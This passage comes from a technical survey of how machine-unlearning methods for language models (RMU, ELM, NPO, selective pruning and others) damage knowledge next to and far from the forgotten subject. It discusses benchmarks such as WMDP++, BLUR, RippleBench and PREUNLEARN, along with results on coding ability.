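| | NPO | 25.3 | 42.3 | 37.4 | 26 |
| | SimNPO | 45.6 | 47.4 | 60.1 | 67 |
| | OrthoGrad | 30.7 | 52.7 | 57.7 | 36 |

**Cybersecurity**

| Model | Method | WMDP | MMLU | Related subjects | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 44.4 | 60.1 | 55.5 | 97 |
| | RMU | 26.6 | 23.0 | 25.5 | 25 |
| | ELM | 30.2 | 53.9 | 51.5 | 38 |
| | NPO | 36.2 | 49.0 | 42.5 | 77 |
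| | SimNPO | 27.6 | 37.1 | 29.0 | 35 |
| | OrthoGrad | 27.6 | 41.1 | 29.0 | 57 |
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 41.8 | 58.7 | 56.5 | 96 |
| | RMU | 30.4 | 57.6 | 52.0 | 46 |
| | ELM | 29.3 | 52.8 | 48.0 | 35 |
| | NPO | 32.5 | 42.3 | 38.0 | 56 |
| | SimNPO | 34.0 | 47.4 | 50.0 | 62 |
| | OrthoGrad | 25.0 | 44.1 | 29.5 | 30 |

RMU on Zephyr-7B is the clearest case of hidden damage. In biology, the MMLU score drops from 58.7% to 57.6% and the score on related subjects from 72.0% to 69.2%, but the score on the boundary questions drops from 98% to 47%. The boundary score is coarse because it comes from 100 questions, but sampling error can't explain a 51-point drop.

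The contrast looks somewhat larger in the raw numbers than it is, because a score that starts at 98% can fall further than one that starts at 58.7%. A fairer comparison divides each loss by the distance between the original score and chance. By that measure, RMU removed 3% of Zephyr's above-chance score on MMLU, 6% on the related subjects and 70% on the boundary questions. The loss was larger on the boundary questions than on MMLU in 18 of the 20 comparisons. Both exceptions come from Llama in cybersecurity, where NPO removed 28% on the boundary questions and 32% on MMLU, and RMU left the model no better than chance on either.

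Only RMU on Zephyr supports Diamant and colleagues' description of MMLU scores as largely stable. Every other unlearned model in their tables lost at least 5.9 points. Any developer who ran MMLU would notice the damage RMU did to Llama-3-8B. The score fell from 60% to 40% when the target was biology, and to 23%, slightly worse than guessing, when the target was cybersecurity.

The Llama collapse may be due more to the settings than to RMU itself. Diamant and colleagues used the unlearned Zephyr that Li and colleagues had released, but they had to tune RMU for Llama themselves and chose α = 5. If this α is the retain weight in RMU's loss, it is far below the values of 350 to 1,600 that Li and colleagues chose for their models, and a weak retain term would let the damage spread.

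They also conclude that MMLU is too coarse even on the relevant subjects alone. That conclusion is too strong, because their set of related subjects leaves out virology and computer security, the two whose scores fell most in the 2024 results. A developer who had checked those two would have seen that something was wrong with Zephyr. The boundary questions give more detail about the damage, and they matter most for subjects that MMLU doesn't cover.

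The boundary scores aren't a fair way to rank the methods either. In each domain and for each model, the method that kept the most boundary knowledge also removed the least WMDP knowledge. For example, SimNPO kept 67% on Zephyr's biology boundary questions but left the WMDP biology score at 45.6%, so some of its apparent precision is weaker forgetting.

OrthoGrad kept Llama's MMLU accuracy at 53.8% after biology unlearning, but the model's boundary accuracy fell from 100% to 38%. These results fit the earlier point that a retain set protects only abilities whose gradients overlap with the retain set's.

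### Topic, style or vocabulary?

GPT-5.2 wrote the boundary questions using the hazardous ones as a reference. For biology, it was instructed to copy their format and technical depth but keep to safe topics such as molecular mechanisms, viral evolution and diagnostic principles. For cybersecurity, it was instructed to keep the "attacker-mindset" of the originals but leave out working exploit code. A boundary question therefore resembles a WMDP question in topic, vocabulary, difficulty and layout, and an unlearned model could fail it because of any of these similarities.

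The quality of the questions is uncertain too. A human expert checked the cybersecurity set and found the questions relevant, correct and safe. No expert checked the biology set, because that would have taken too much of specialists' time. Three language models, including GPT-5.2 itself, judged it instead.

The original models' scores are also suspiciously high. Llama-3-8B got all 100 biology questions right, compared with 69% on WMDP biology, even though GPT-5.2 had instructions to write the questions at PhD level. The questions may be easier than they sound, or the wrong options may be easy to rule out. Researchers could check by showing a model the four options without the question and seeing how often it still picks the right one. If it often did, the fall to 47% would still be a real loss, but of something more basic than expert knowledge of biology.

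Some of the loss may be correct forgetting, because the cybersecurity questions cover how software vulnerabilities work and how attackers corrupt a program's memory. A model that had never read offensive security material would probably do worse on them too.

Thaker and colleagues ran an experiment that helps separate the explanations. They replaced one random wrong option in MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the biology forget set. They excluded 265 questions containing "except" or "not", for which the new option might have been correct. The correct option stayed in place, so the change should have made the questions slightly easier, and the original Zephyr-7B did generally score higher.

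The RMU version lost about 28 points across MMLU and ended close to chance. A variant of RMU with extra training to make the forgetting more robust did worse than chance in every category tested. Naming a virus in a wrong answer doesn't change the subject of an algebra question, so for RMU the vocabulary alone can lower the model's scores. This fits the mechanism that Shone and Dunlap later described, in which certain text triggers noise inside the model.

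Unlearning can lower accuracy even on questions that weren't written to resemble WMDP. MMLU's virology questions date from 2020, before WMDP existed, and accuracy on them still fell to about chance in two of Li and colleagues' three models. Those questions do share much of their vocabulary with the forget set.

Diamant and colleagues also show that a low boundary score need not mean lost knowledge. When they put solved example questions before each biology boundary question, the original models still scored 99% or 100%. ELM's version of Zephyr, which had scored only 28% without examples, reached 77% with hazardous examples and 93% with other boundary questions as examples. The model still had most of the knowledge but had stopped using it when a question came without examples.

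The other four methods went the opposite way on both models. RMU's version of Zephyr fell from 47% to 25% after boundary examples, and SimNPO's fell from 67% to 25%. Most of these models scored exactly 25%, the score a model gets by always giving the same letter if the right answers are spread evenly over the four letters. More specialist text in the prompt apparently made them stop distinguishing between the options. This would be expected if the subject's vocabulary triggers the failure, though a long run of questions in the WMDP format could also trigger it.

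To separate the effects of topic and style, researchers would need questions that vary the two independently. GPT-5.2 could write expert questions about volcanoes in the same format, and plainly worded ones about viruses. If the model could still answer the volcano questions but not the plain virus questions, researchers could rule out style as the main cause. So far, the evidence on RMU points to vocabulary more than to layout, but it doesn't show whether a model could lose knowledge of a harmless topic that shares none of the forget set's vocabulary.

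### Questions that mix the two sides

The SARS-CoV-2 experiment works because it breaks the separation that most benchmarks keep between questions about the forgotten material and questions about everything else. When the two are separate, a method can do well on both by training the model to recognise questions about the forgotten material and respond badly only to those.

Thaker and colleagues found an extreme case in ECO, a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. It uses a classifier to spot questions about the forgotten subject and scrambles them before the model reads them. The standard testing software puts a line naming the topic above each question. Many MMLU topics contain the word "college" and no WMDP topics do, and ECO's classifier had learned to rely on this difference. When Thaker and colleagues removed the line, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37%, below the 50%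 expected from random guessing.

Real questions often combine subjects the model should have forgotten with subjects it should still know. Thaker and colleagues tested this using TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors, by joining two of its questions into one prompt. The first asked about an author the model should have forgotten, and the second about one it should still know. A model retrained without the forgotten authors made up an answer to the first and got the second right, which is the desired behaviour.

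The unlearned models had trouble when a prompt combined a retained question with one they should have blocked. A model trained to prefer refusals declined the whole prompt. In one example, ECO treated the whole prompt as harmless and answered both questions correctly, but more often it treated both as forbidden. Both methods had scored well on retained questions asked alone. Gradient ascent scored about the same on retained questions whether they were asked alone or in combination, but its score was lower to begin with.

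In *BLUR*, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) expanded these experiments into a benchmark covering four unlearning datasets. For WMDP, they paired hazardous biology and chemistry questions with others from a pool of 713 on seven college subjects, such as astronomy and sociology. They also replaced wrong answer options in MMLU questions with terms from a long list of forget-set vocabulary, sometimes several in one question. For example, one abstract algebra question has the options 0, 4, 6 and "Mpro", the name of a coronavirus protein.

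Existing methods did much worse on BLUR than on the original benchmarks. Some seemed to have made the model respond to particular keywords with wrong or random answers. Hu and colleagues also found that simple methods such as gradient ascent, which usually rank below newer ones, often matched or beat them.

The reversal probably occurs because gradient ascent makes a model somewhat worse on many ordinary questions, which lowers its MMLU score and leaves little further damage for an extra keyword to do. RMU does most of its damage when certain words appear, and MMLU seldom contains them. Ranking methods by MMLU therefore favours those whose damage rarely shows up on its questions, regardless of how much damage they do in total.

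Some mixed questions have no agreed right answer. Hu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraine. Botox is botulinum toxin, which is both a medicine and a potential weapon, so the question involves both knowledge the model should forget and knowledge it should keep.

### Searching for knowledge holes

All the tests described so far use multiple choice or short factual answers. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) uses open-ended answers instead. It defines a knowledge hole as a sensible question that the original model answers well, that the unlearned model answers badly, and that can't be answered from the forget set. The last condition avoids counting knowledge that the developer meant to remove as damage.

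They looked for gaps in the model's abilities in two ways. First, they took keywords from the forget set and had a language model write harmless questions using them. For example, a text about mixing two chemicals into a bomb might lead to a question about mixing ingredients in a kitchen. Another language model then scored the answers from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant the answer was incomplete or unintelligible.

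For RMU, they used the same released Zephyr-7B that Diamant and colleagues later tested, so much of the best-known evidence for hidden damage concerns a single edited model. They applied the other three methods to Mistral-7B-Instruct, with a forget set of 50 harmful samples on topics such as drug abuse and weapons. LLMU is gradient ascent with an added loss that pairs harmful prompts with irrelevant replies.

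| Method | Keyword questions with the lowest score | MMLU before and after |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 45.7% | 58.5 → 57.4 |
| LLMU | 38.5% | 53.5 → 51.2 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 75.2% | 53.5 → 51.6 |
| NPO with a retain term | 31.7% | 53.5 → 53.6 |

None of the original models' answers to these questions got the lowest score. The most striking case is NPO, where the MMLU score rose by 0.1 points while almost a third of the answers became useless. There were 105 questions for RMU and 161 for the other methods.

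Other standard benchmarks did detect part of the damage. On ARC-easy, a set of simple science questions, LLMU lowered Mistral's score by 10.7 points and gradient ascent lowered it by 7.4. All three methods raised Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, but they had used TruthfulQA as their retain set, so the improvement mostly reflects training on the benchmark itself.

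For RMU, Ko and colleagues started with 1,000 questions and discarded nearly 900 as invalid or as answerable from the forget set. They think they had to discard so many because the biology forget set consists of research papers, which contain a great deal of harmless information. Their count of holes is therefore conservative, because it leaves out harmless facts that appear in those papers, such as ordinary facts about the immune system, which users would still miss.

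In the second search, Ko and colleagues trained another model by trial and error to write questions, rewarding it most when a valid question drew gibberish from the unlearned model. They kept the questions with the top reward, filtered them and removed near-duplicates, which left 75 for RMU. The unlearned model's answers got the lowest score on 98.7% of these. But they had selected these questions because the unlearned model failed them, so this figure doesn't measure how often it fails in general.

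The search does show that such questions exist and aren't exotic. For example, the RMU model failed on a harmless prompt about how virology relates to other sciences such as medicine and biochemistry. The original model's answers to the 75 questions averaged 7.7 out of 10, and the unlearned model's averaged 1.04.

Ko and colleagues call these holes "latent" and present the search as a way to reach unrelated topics. But for RMU, the questions it found were about as varied in meaning as the keyword questions, and the researchers think the search stayed near the forgotten subject. The 75 questions are therefore weak evidence that RMU damages distant subjects. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to models that also read images, and defines closeness by the model's internal representations instead of keywords.

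Finally, Ko and colleagues tried to use the holes to repair the model unlearned with LLMU. Simply training the model on them restored its performance on the keyword questions but also brought back some of the harmful content. The share of harmful answers on the forget set rose from zero to 10% with one training loss and to 90% with another.

They then started over from the original model, with 600 of the discovered questions and 100 of the keyword questions in the retain set, and repeated this for three rounds with newly discovered questions each time. The share of keyword questions with the lowest score fell from 38.5% to 8.1%, rose to 65.2%, then fell to 27.6%, even though 100 of those questions were in the retain set throughout. MMLU wouldn't have detected swings like these, and neither would a fixed list of boundary questions run once on an earlier version of the model.

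## Does the damage fade with distance from the forgotten subject?

MMLU mostly tests knowledge that is far from hazardous biology, and boundary questions test knowledge right next to it. Neither measures the effect on subjects in between. A model that has forgotten anthrax might also get worse at influenza, a little worse at allergies and no worse at the history of film, or it might get somewhat worse at everything.

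In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured how damage varies with distance by asking questions at graded distances from the forgotten subject. They call the spread of damage a ripple effect and think some of it is unavoidable. If a model can piece together a dangerous capability from harmless knowledge, removing the capability means removing some of that knowledge too. Other damage is incidental. For example, a method might suppress knowledge of two scientists together because their names often appear in the same texts, even if their work is unrelated.

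### Questions at graded distances

Rinberg and colleagues had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 name the topic of each of the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, which gave them 584 topics. For example, a question about the production of anthrax toxin got the topic *Bacillus anthracis*.

For each topic, they then searched English Wikipedia for the 1,000 most similar articles. The search compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that another model computes from each article's text. Two articles count as similar if their embeddings point in similar directions. Claude extracted facts from each article and wrote five multiple-choice questions about them. The benchmark has 352,961 different questions.

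One simple measure of distance is an article's rank in the search results. For the topic "Influenza B virus", the top ten include other influenza viruses, rhinoviruses appear between ranks 50 and 100, and herd immunity and DNA sequencing appear between 250 and 500. Results past rank 500 have essentially nothing to do with flu and include Wikipedia's "Lists of films". Rinberg and colleagues also measure distance directly by embedding similarity.

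The ripple curve is the average loss of accuracy at each distance:

$$R(x) = \mathbb{E}_{c'\,:\,d(c,c')=x}\big[A_{\text{original}}(c') - A_{\text{unlearned}}(c')\big]$$

Here c is a forgotten topic, c′ is another topic at distance x from it, and A is a model's accuracy on the questions about c′. If the original model gets 80% of the questions at rank 10 right and the unlearned model gets 55%, the curve's height at rank 10 is 25 points. If they score 80% and 77% at rank 800, its height there is 3 points.

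A developer would want the damage to be high near the forgotten subject and low far from it. Rinberg and colleagues don't specify how it should fall in between, because that depends on how much neighbouring knowledge the developer is willing to lose.

Paid crowd workers checked the benchmark's ranking of how closely topics are related. They saw a topic and two of its neighbours and chose the more closely related one. When one neighbour was in the top ten and the other was distant, their choice matched the ranking 85% to 97% of the time. When both were distant, it matched no more often than chance. The ranking therefore separates near neighbours from distant ones but is unreliable for finer comparisons.

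The far end of the curve may also exaggerate the damage to distant knowledge. The 584 topics have overlapping neighbours, so each question appears in the data at almost eight different distances on average. The model has forgotten hazardous biology as a whole, and an article 600 places away from smallpox might be the third closest to botulinum toxin. Any damage to it then counts as both near and distant. If a third of the questions at rank 600 were close to another forgotten topic and lost 30 points, while the truly distant ones lost only 3, the curve would show a loss of 12 points at that rank. Rinberg and colleagues considered counting each question only at its smallest distance but chose the average for simplicity.

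### Eight methods on one model

Eight unlearning methods were tested on Llama3-8B-Instruct, using unlearned models that a separate team had released. All eight did the most damage near the forgotten topics. For nearly all of them, accuracy recovered as distance from those topics grew, though how much it recovered depended on the method.

With ELM, accuracy recovered smoothly with distance from the forgotten subject, but TAR and GradDiff caused steep losses at every distance. In the first version of the paper, both lowered accuracy on material closest to the target by more than 25% relative to the original model. GradDiff combines gradient ascent with a retain term, which uses a retain set, so its widespread losses show that having a retain set is not enough to keep the damage local.

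Two other methods, representation rerouting and PullBack & proJect (PB&J), returned almost to the original model's accuracy at far distances. Representation rerouting trains the model to give unwanted topics internal activations unrelated to their old ones, and PB&J also works on the activations. Earlier MMLU evaluations of the same released models found only minimal losses for all eight methods, so they did not show these differences.

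The curves don't give a fair ranking of the methods, though. Rinberg and colleagues compared losses at ranks 1, 50 and 500 and found that methods that forgot more near the target also tended to lose more at a distance. A method that lost little at a distance may simply have forgotten less. A fair comparison would first tune all eight methods to the same accuracy on the forgotten topics.

The damage also depends on how long unlearning runs. The other team saved each model at eight points during unlearning. With RMU, accuracy kept falling from one saved version to the next, while with ELM it dropped sharply near the target at first and then partly recovered. Stopping ELM early could therefore cause more spillover than letting it finish, whereas stopping RMU early would cause less.

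### Forgetting fifty passages of Wikipedia

RippleBench covers only one forgotten subject, but Su, Shah and Le (2026) varied the subject in *PREUNLEARN*. They took Wikipedia passages from WikiText-103 and used embeddings to sort them into ten well-separated clusters, which they treated as domains. They drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each cluster, unlearned each of the 100 sets separately, and measured how much the model's perplexity rose on the forget set itself, on other passages from the same domain, and on passages from the other nine domains.

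They did this with two open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and three methods: gradient ascent without a retain term, NPO, and UNDIAL, which trains a model to imitate its own predictions but with lower scores for the words it should forget.

On average, the damage faded with distance from the forgotten subject for both models and all three methods. With gradient ascent on Llama, perplexity rose 5.2-fold on the forget set, 3.8-fold in the same domain and 2.4-fold in the other domains. On Qwen, gradient ascent raised perplexity on the forget set almost 13-fold.

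NPO and UNDIAL had far smaller effects, including on the forget set, where perplexity rose by only 5% to 65%. Su and colleagues used the same default training settings throughout instead of tuning each method to forget equally well, so a developer can't use their results to tell which method would do the least damage for the same amount of forgetting.

Perplexity can rise without a loss of knowledge, because a model can assign a lower probability to an article's exact wording and still retain the facts in it. Su and colleagues tested for this in Llama after gradient ascent, using multiple-choice questions about the same passages.

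| Text | Rise in perplexity | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97-fold | 61.4% | 52.1% | 9.3 |
| Same domain | 3.49-fold | 57.9% | 54.3% | 3.6 |
| Other domains | 2.31-fold | 59.0% | 56.2% | 2.9 |

Accuracy fell in the same order as perplexity rose, but it fell only 0.7 points more on passages from the same domain than on passages from unrelated ones. Measured by accuracy, the damage therefore drops sharply outside the forget set and then barely changes with topic. Measured by perplexity, it fades more evenly. The logarithms of the perplexity ratios give increases in average loss of about 1.60 on the forget set, 1.25 in the same domain and 0.84 in the others. The increase on unrelated text is thus over half of that on the forget set, compared with less than a third for the drop in accuracy.

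The model still answered 52% of the questions about the forgotten passages correctly, so it had lost fairly little knowledge even though its perplexity had risen fivefold. This check covers only one method on one model, and Su and colleagues don't treat it as a general validation of perplexity.

They also report that damage varies with the choice of forget set, which would matter to a developer who can choose between several. They give this spread as 2.15 for gradient ascent on Llama. That figure may be a copying error, because it is also the ratio of the 5.20-fold rise on the forget set to the 2.42-fold rise in other domains. Their comparison of domain pairs under NPO and UNDIAL is better evidence, and shows that forgetting some domains causes wider damage than forgetting others and that some domains are more easily damaged. In a separate analysis, the distance between the average embeddings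 of the two texts was the strongest single predictor of damage.

Fifty passages are also a much smaller target than a whole subject. A developer who wants a model to forget warships would want it to forget other passages about warships too, but Su and colleagues count any loss there as collateral damage. Their middle category therefore mixes knowledge a developer might want to keep with knowledge they might want to remove.

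### How badly do the nearest neighbours suffer?

Rinberg and colleagues found that unlearned models did badly on WMDP questions but much better on RippleBench questions about the closest neighbouring topics. They call this the "bomb-next-door" gap and conclude that unlearning is very localised. Diamant and colleagues seem to have found the opposite with WMDP++, where RMU more than halved Zephyr's accuracy on the biology boundary questions.

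The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because both benchmarks show neighbouring subjects losing less than the target, although they differ on how much less. RMU removed 84% of Zephyr's above-chance score on the WMDP biology questions and 70% on the boundary questions. In biology, the boundary score fell by a smaller share in all ten combinations of model and method, but the difference was never more than 14 percentage points.

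Rinberg and colleagues attribute the gap they found to current methods suppressing particular wordings instead of changing the underlying concepts. They suggest that a model may have unlearned only the exact items used in training. That can't be literally true of a model trained on the standard WMDP forget set for biology, because that set consists of research papers, not the test questions. Such a model would have to be reacting to something the papers and the questions share, such as technical vocabulary.

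Differences in the style of the questions could then explain much of the disagreement. The boundary questions imitate WMDP's, whereas the RippleBench questions come from the main facts in Wikipedia articles, some of which aren't about science. The closest neighbours of "2001 anthrax attacks" include Bruce Edwards Ivins and a data leak at the genetics company 23andMe. A model with badly damaged knowledge of microbiology might still answer questions about those. The effect of question style on these scores is conjecture, though Thaker and colleagues' SARS-CoV-2 experiment gives it some indirect support.

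Some near neighbours are related to the forgotten subject only by name. For "Agent Orange", the seven nearest include an album, the blood orange and the colour orange. Rinberg and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the problem, and they list such double meanings as a second possible cause of the gap. If a fifth of the nearest questions were about topics like these and accuracy on them did not fall, a 30-point drop on the rest would average out to 24 points.

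The retain set is another possible explanation. RMU's usual retain set and RippleBench's questions both come from Wikipedia, so the retain loss may protect the kind of knowledge the benchmark tests but not the knowledge needed for specialist questions like those in WMDP. This too is conjecture, but researchers could test it by building a version of the benchmark from textbooks, which the method allows.

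The answer key may also widen the gap. In RippleBench, the right answer is C for 44.1% of the questions, B for 37.6%, A for 10.2% and D for 8.1%. A model so damaged that it always picks C would score 44% on RippleBench and about 25% on WMDP, which would look like better knowledge of the neighbours. Rinberg and colleagues argue that the imbalance doesn't affect the ripple curve because the original and unlearned models answer the same questions. That holds only if unlearning doesn't change a model's bias towards certain letters. If the original model scores 80%, a version that always answers C loses 36 points and one that always answers D loses 72, though neither version's answers depend on the questions. Several of the unlearned models in WMDP++ appeared to settle on one letter.

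The gap Rinberg and colleagues found is much smaller when they plot accuracy against the similarity of embeddings instead of rank, since ranks exaggerate small differences between close articles. They cite the fact that crowd workers did about equally well on near and far questions as evidence that the benchmark's construction didn't cause the gap. But this compares RippleBench questions only with one another, and the RippleBench questions could still be easier than the WMDP questions.

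Tuning explains only some of the disagreement. General damage may account for part of Llama's low boundary score under RMU, but hardly for Zephyr's. Rinberg and colleagues also tested RMU on Zephyr. Giving both sets of questions to one copy of Zephyr would show how much of the disagreement comes from the questions, but neither team did this.

### Does the curve depend only on the method?

Rinberg and colleagues repeated part of their experiment on Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and a compressed version of Yi-34B. They report that the curves were nearly identical across models and suggest that the ripple effect comes from the unlearning method rather than the model. If so, a developer could measure the curve on a small model and expect a similar one on a larger model.

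Most of the evidence for this comes from ELM, which the paper tests on all four models. Rohit Gandikota, one of the paper's authors, also led the work on ELM. The paper lists RMU runs only for Llama and Zephyr. In WMDP++, biology unlearning with RMU barely changed MMLU accuracy on Zephyr but reduced it by a third on Llama.

The settings are the most obvious explanation. For Llama, Diamant and colleagues chose the lowest α they tried, which probably left the retain term too weak. They also set the scale of the random target activations to 30 for biology and 100 for cybersecurity, whereas RMU's creators had used 6.5 on Zephyr. The larger values pushed the activations on hazardous text much further. Llama's MMLU accuracy fell furthest with the cybersecurity settings, which also had ten times the learning rate of the biology settings. But the subject being forgotten differed too, so this comparison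 doesn't isolate the effect of the settings.

ELM is a harder case for the claim because its creators released both of the models that Diamant and colleagues tested. After biology unlearning, MMLU accuracy fell by about 6 points on each, but accuracy on high-school and college biology fell by 8 points on Llama and 26 on Zephyr. Adding solved boundary questions to the prompt restored most of Zephyr's boundary score but lowered Llama's from 48% to 46%. Knowing which unlearning method was used is therefore not enough to predict the damage. The differences may come from the models themselves or from different settings that ELM's creators chose for each.

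The nearly identical curves could still be correct. RippleBench averages over thousands of questions at each distance, so two models could fail on different questions and still lose the same amount on average. Testing every method on the same questions may also make the curves look more alike. Rinberg and colleagues notice small bumps at the same distances for every method and attribute them to the questions.

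The paper's saved models are evidence against the strongest version of the claim. RMU on Llama produced a different curve at each stage of training, even though the method and original model stayed the same. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that ELM has a similar average effect on Wikipedia questions across a few models of 7 to 34 billion parameters. To test the broader claim, researchers would need to vary the retain weight and the length of training on one model, then repeat those settings on other models. Even then, the result might not hold for the much larger models that companies now deploy.

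### Distance within an encyclopaedia

Both studies generally find that damage is greatest on the forgotten subject, weaker on nearby subjects and weaker still in unrelated domains. With gradient ascent, TAR and GradDiff, the damage is still substantial at the greatest distances tested. However, all of these distances are within encyclopaedic English. RippleBench uses multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia articles, and Su and colleagues use Wikipedia passages for both the forget set and the evaluation.

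Embeddings also reflect an article's form as well as its topic. As articles get further from virology, their vocabulary changes, and so does the kind of fact that questions ask for. This may be a mechanism for an influenza protein but a date for a film. Chang and Lee's experiments suggest that the kind of question can matter as much as its topic, and a ripple curve can't separate the two effects.

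The far end of a ripple curve is a poor guide to how well a model writes code or holds a conversation, because these tasks differ from encyclopaedia articles in form as well as topic. One of the unrelated articles in RippleBench, for example, is about the database software Berkeley DB. A multiple-choice question about that article tests recall of a fact, and a model could answer it correctly but still fail to write a working program that uses Berkeley DB.

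The ripple curve can be defined without multiple-choice questions. Rinberg and colleagues note that the share of programs that pass their tests could replace accuracy, and they name code repositories as a source for future versions of the benchmark.

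## What happens to coding ability?

A model that has become slightly worse at English can still write a readable paragraph, but one missing bracket stops a program from running. Two common coding tests, HumanEval and MBPP, are similarly strict because researchers run the model's short Python functions against test cases. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so each one is worth about 0.6 percentage points.

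A model may lose coding ability when a developer tries to remove that skill, particular code (such as a copyrighted file), or a different subject, such as hazardous biology. Lower coding scores count as damage unless the developer meant to remove the skill itself.

### Removing the whole skill

An early approach was to find the neurons that a model uses for code and delete them. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, call this selective pruning. They ran each model on code from GitHub and on the Pile, a large collection of general text from which they had filtered out GitHub. They then gave each neuron n a score:

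$$\text{Score}(n) = \frac{\text{Importance}(D_{\text{forget}}, n)}{\text{Importance}(D_{\text{retain}}, n) + \epsilon}$$

Importance here is usually the neuron's average absolute activation on that text, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.9 on code and 0.1 on general text scores about 9. One that averages 0.9 on both scores about 1, and deleting it would probably hurt the model's general text as much as its code.

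Pochinkov and Schoots deleted the highest-scoring 2% of neurons in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. They then recalculated the scores on the damaged model and repeated both steps until no neurons were left. They did this with three families of open models (OPT, Galactica and Pythia) of up to about 7 billion parameters, and with RoBERTa, a smaller model that fills in missing words.

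In the largest OPT model, pruning that removed about 80% of the accuracy on code also removed about 20% of the accuracy on general text. When the drop on general text was limited to 5%, accuracy on code fell by about 35%. Perplexity also rose more on code than on general text, 64-fold compared with twofold, which means the increase in average loss was six times as large on code. Even so, a doubling of perplexity on general text is severe.

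Pythia's coding ability was harder to separate from its general ability than that of the other models. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected the opposite, because the other models had trained with dropout. Dropout randomly switches off neurons during training, which they thought would spread each skill over more neurons. The separation also depended on which neurons they pruned. In a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, the largest gap between the loss on code and the loss on text was 59.6 points when they pruned feed-forward neurons and 28.4 when they pruned neurons in the attention layers, which move information between tokens.

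They also tried to remove Python while keeping code in general. This was harder than removing code and keeping prose, probably because Python shares loops, brackets, variable names and English comments with other programming languages, so few neurons are used only for Python. Their general code collection also included Python. If they left those files in when they measured what the model had kept, they were partly testing the ability they had tried to remove.

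These experiments measure next-token prediction and don't test whether the model can write a program. A model can predict indentation and closing brackets well and still fail to write code that runs, so even the 35% loss might have left it unable to write useful code. Pochinkov and Schoots also leave open whether pruning removes knowledge of programming or only the ability to handle text that looks like code.

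In *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, Li, Sun and Weng (2025) tried to remove either Python coding or simple maths from four open models of 2 to 70 billion parameters. They tested coding with MBPP, running the programs the models wrote, and maths with the word problems in GSM8K. Neither of their two methods involves training.

The first method, Neuron Adjust, changes the values of individual neurons as the model runs. For each neuron, they recorded the typical value and spread on the skill to forget ($\mu_f$, $\sigma_f$) and on the skill to keep ($\mu_r$, $\sigma_r$). If a new value v looks more typical of the skill to forget, the method will usually replace it with

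$$v' = 2\mu_r - \left(\mu_r + \sigma_r\,\frac{v-\mu_f}{\sigma_f}\right)$$

The part in brackets moves v to the matching place in the other skill's range, and the rest of the formula reflects it around that skill's average. Suppose a neuron averages 3 on code with a spread of 1, and 1 on maths with a spread of 0.5. A value of 4 is one spread above the code average, so it first becomes 1.5, which is one spread above the maths average. Reflecting 1.5 around the maths average of 1 then gives 0.5. Li, Sun and Weng applied this formula to between 0.5% and 3% of neurons.

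Their other method, Key Space Detection, uses the activations of all the neurons in a layer together. Activations for maths problems cluster together, apart from those for coding problems. The method draws a box around the activations for the unwanted skill. If a request's activations fall inside the box, the model stops and the user sees the message "Your query is not valid." In the last layer of Llama-3-8B, a box extending 15 standard deviations in every direction contained nearly all the maths problems and no coding problems. Coding problems began to fall inside the box only when it extended beyond 20 standard deviations.

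Key Space Detection usually cut performance on the removed skill by more than 80%, and performance on other skills and MMLU by less than 10%. The table shows the results when Li, Sun and Weng removed coding and maths together from Llama-3-70B. MBPP+ is a version of MBPP with 35 times as many test cases.

| | MBPP | MBPP+ | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.1% | 51.1% | 47.5% | 64.9% |
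| With Key Space Detection | 0.5% | 0.5% | 8.1% | 64.8% |

The model keeps its ability to code. Its weights are unchanged, and anyone who can run it without the filter gets the original model back. MMLU scores don't drop much because a history question doesn't resemble a request for Python, so the filter lets it through. MBPP+ adds little as a test, because its extra test cases make no difference once the filter has blocked the request. Li, Sun and Weng would need to use differently worded requests, such as asking the model to find a bug in a spreadsheet macro, to show that the filter covers coding and not just MBPP's style of question.

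Neuron Adjust comes closer to removing a skill, since the model still answers. Adjusting more neurons made the model forget more, with little effect on MMLU. The method also worked well for removing English, Spanish or Hindi, but removing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic considerably weakened at least one other language. The researchers suggest that the model handles these languages with shared neurons.

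Li, Sun and Weng also tested selective pruning and found that it could remove maths ability and keep coding ability. When they tried to remove coding and keep maths, the model wrote nonsense after losing just 0.01% of its neurons. They attribute this to neurons that both skills share. The narrow retain set may also have contributed, because they compared code with school maths problems, whereas Pochinkov and Schoots compared it with a broad mix of text. A neuron that matters for ordinary English but not for school maths could therefore have looked safe to delete.

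### Removing particular code

A company may want a coding model to forget a copyrighted file or an insecure way of handling passwords but still write good programs. This is difficult because most of an unwanted file is ordinary code. For example, it may contain `with open(f, "rb")`, a standard way to open a file in Python. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of every token in the unwanted file, including the tokens in ordinary code like this.

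Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code*, tested four existing methods on CodeLlama-7B: gradient ascent, NPO, DPO and FLAT, which teaches the model to prefer a stock refusal. All four scored about 90% on the measure of forgetting copyrighted code, but when each method's forgetting was at its highest, the model solved almost no HumanEval coding problems.

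Some of the damaged models refused to write anything, some repeated a token such as a line break, and some wrote code with broken syntax. One problem was to write a function that computes the average distance of a list of numbers from their mean. The model unlearned with gradient ascent answered only "None". The model unlearned with DPO started a loop but measured distances from the first number in the list.

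Jiang and colleagues think the cause is that these methods lower the probability of whole snippets, including their grammar. Unlike prose, code stops working if it loses some of its grammar. Their alternative, PROD, trains the model to match an edited version of the original model's next-token probabilities. It sets the probability of the unwanted token to zero and rescales the rest, then discards the least likely tokens and rescales again.

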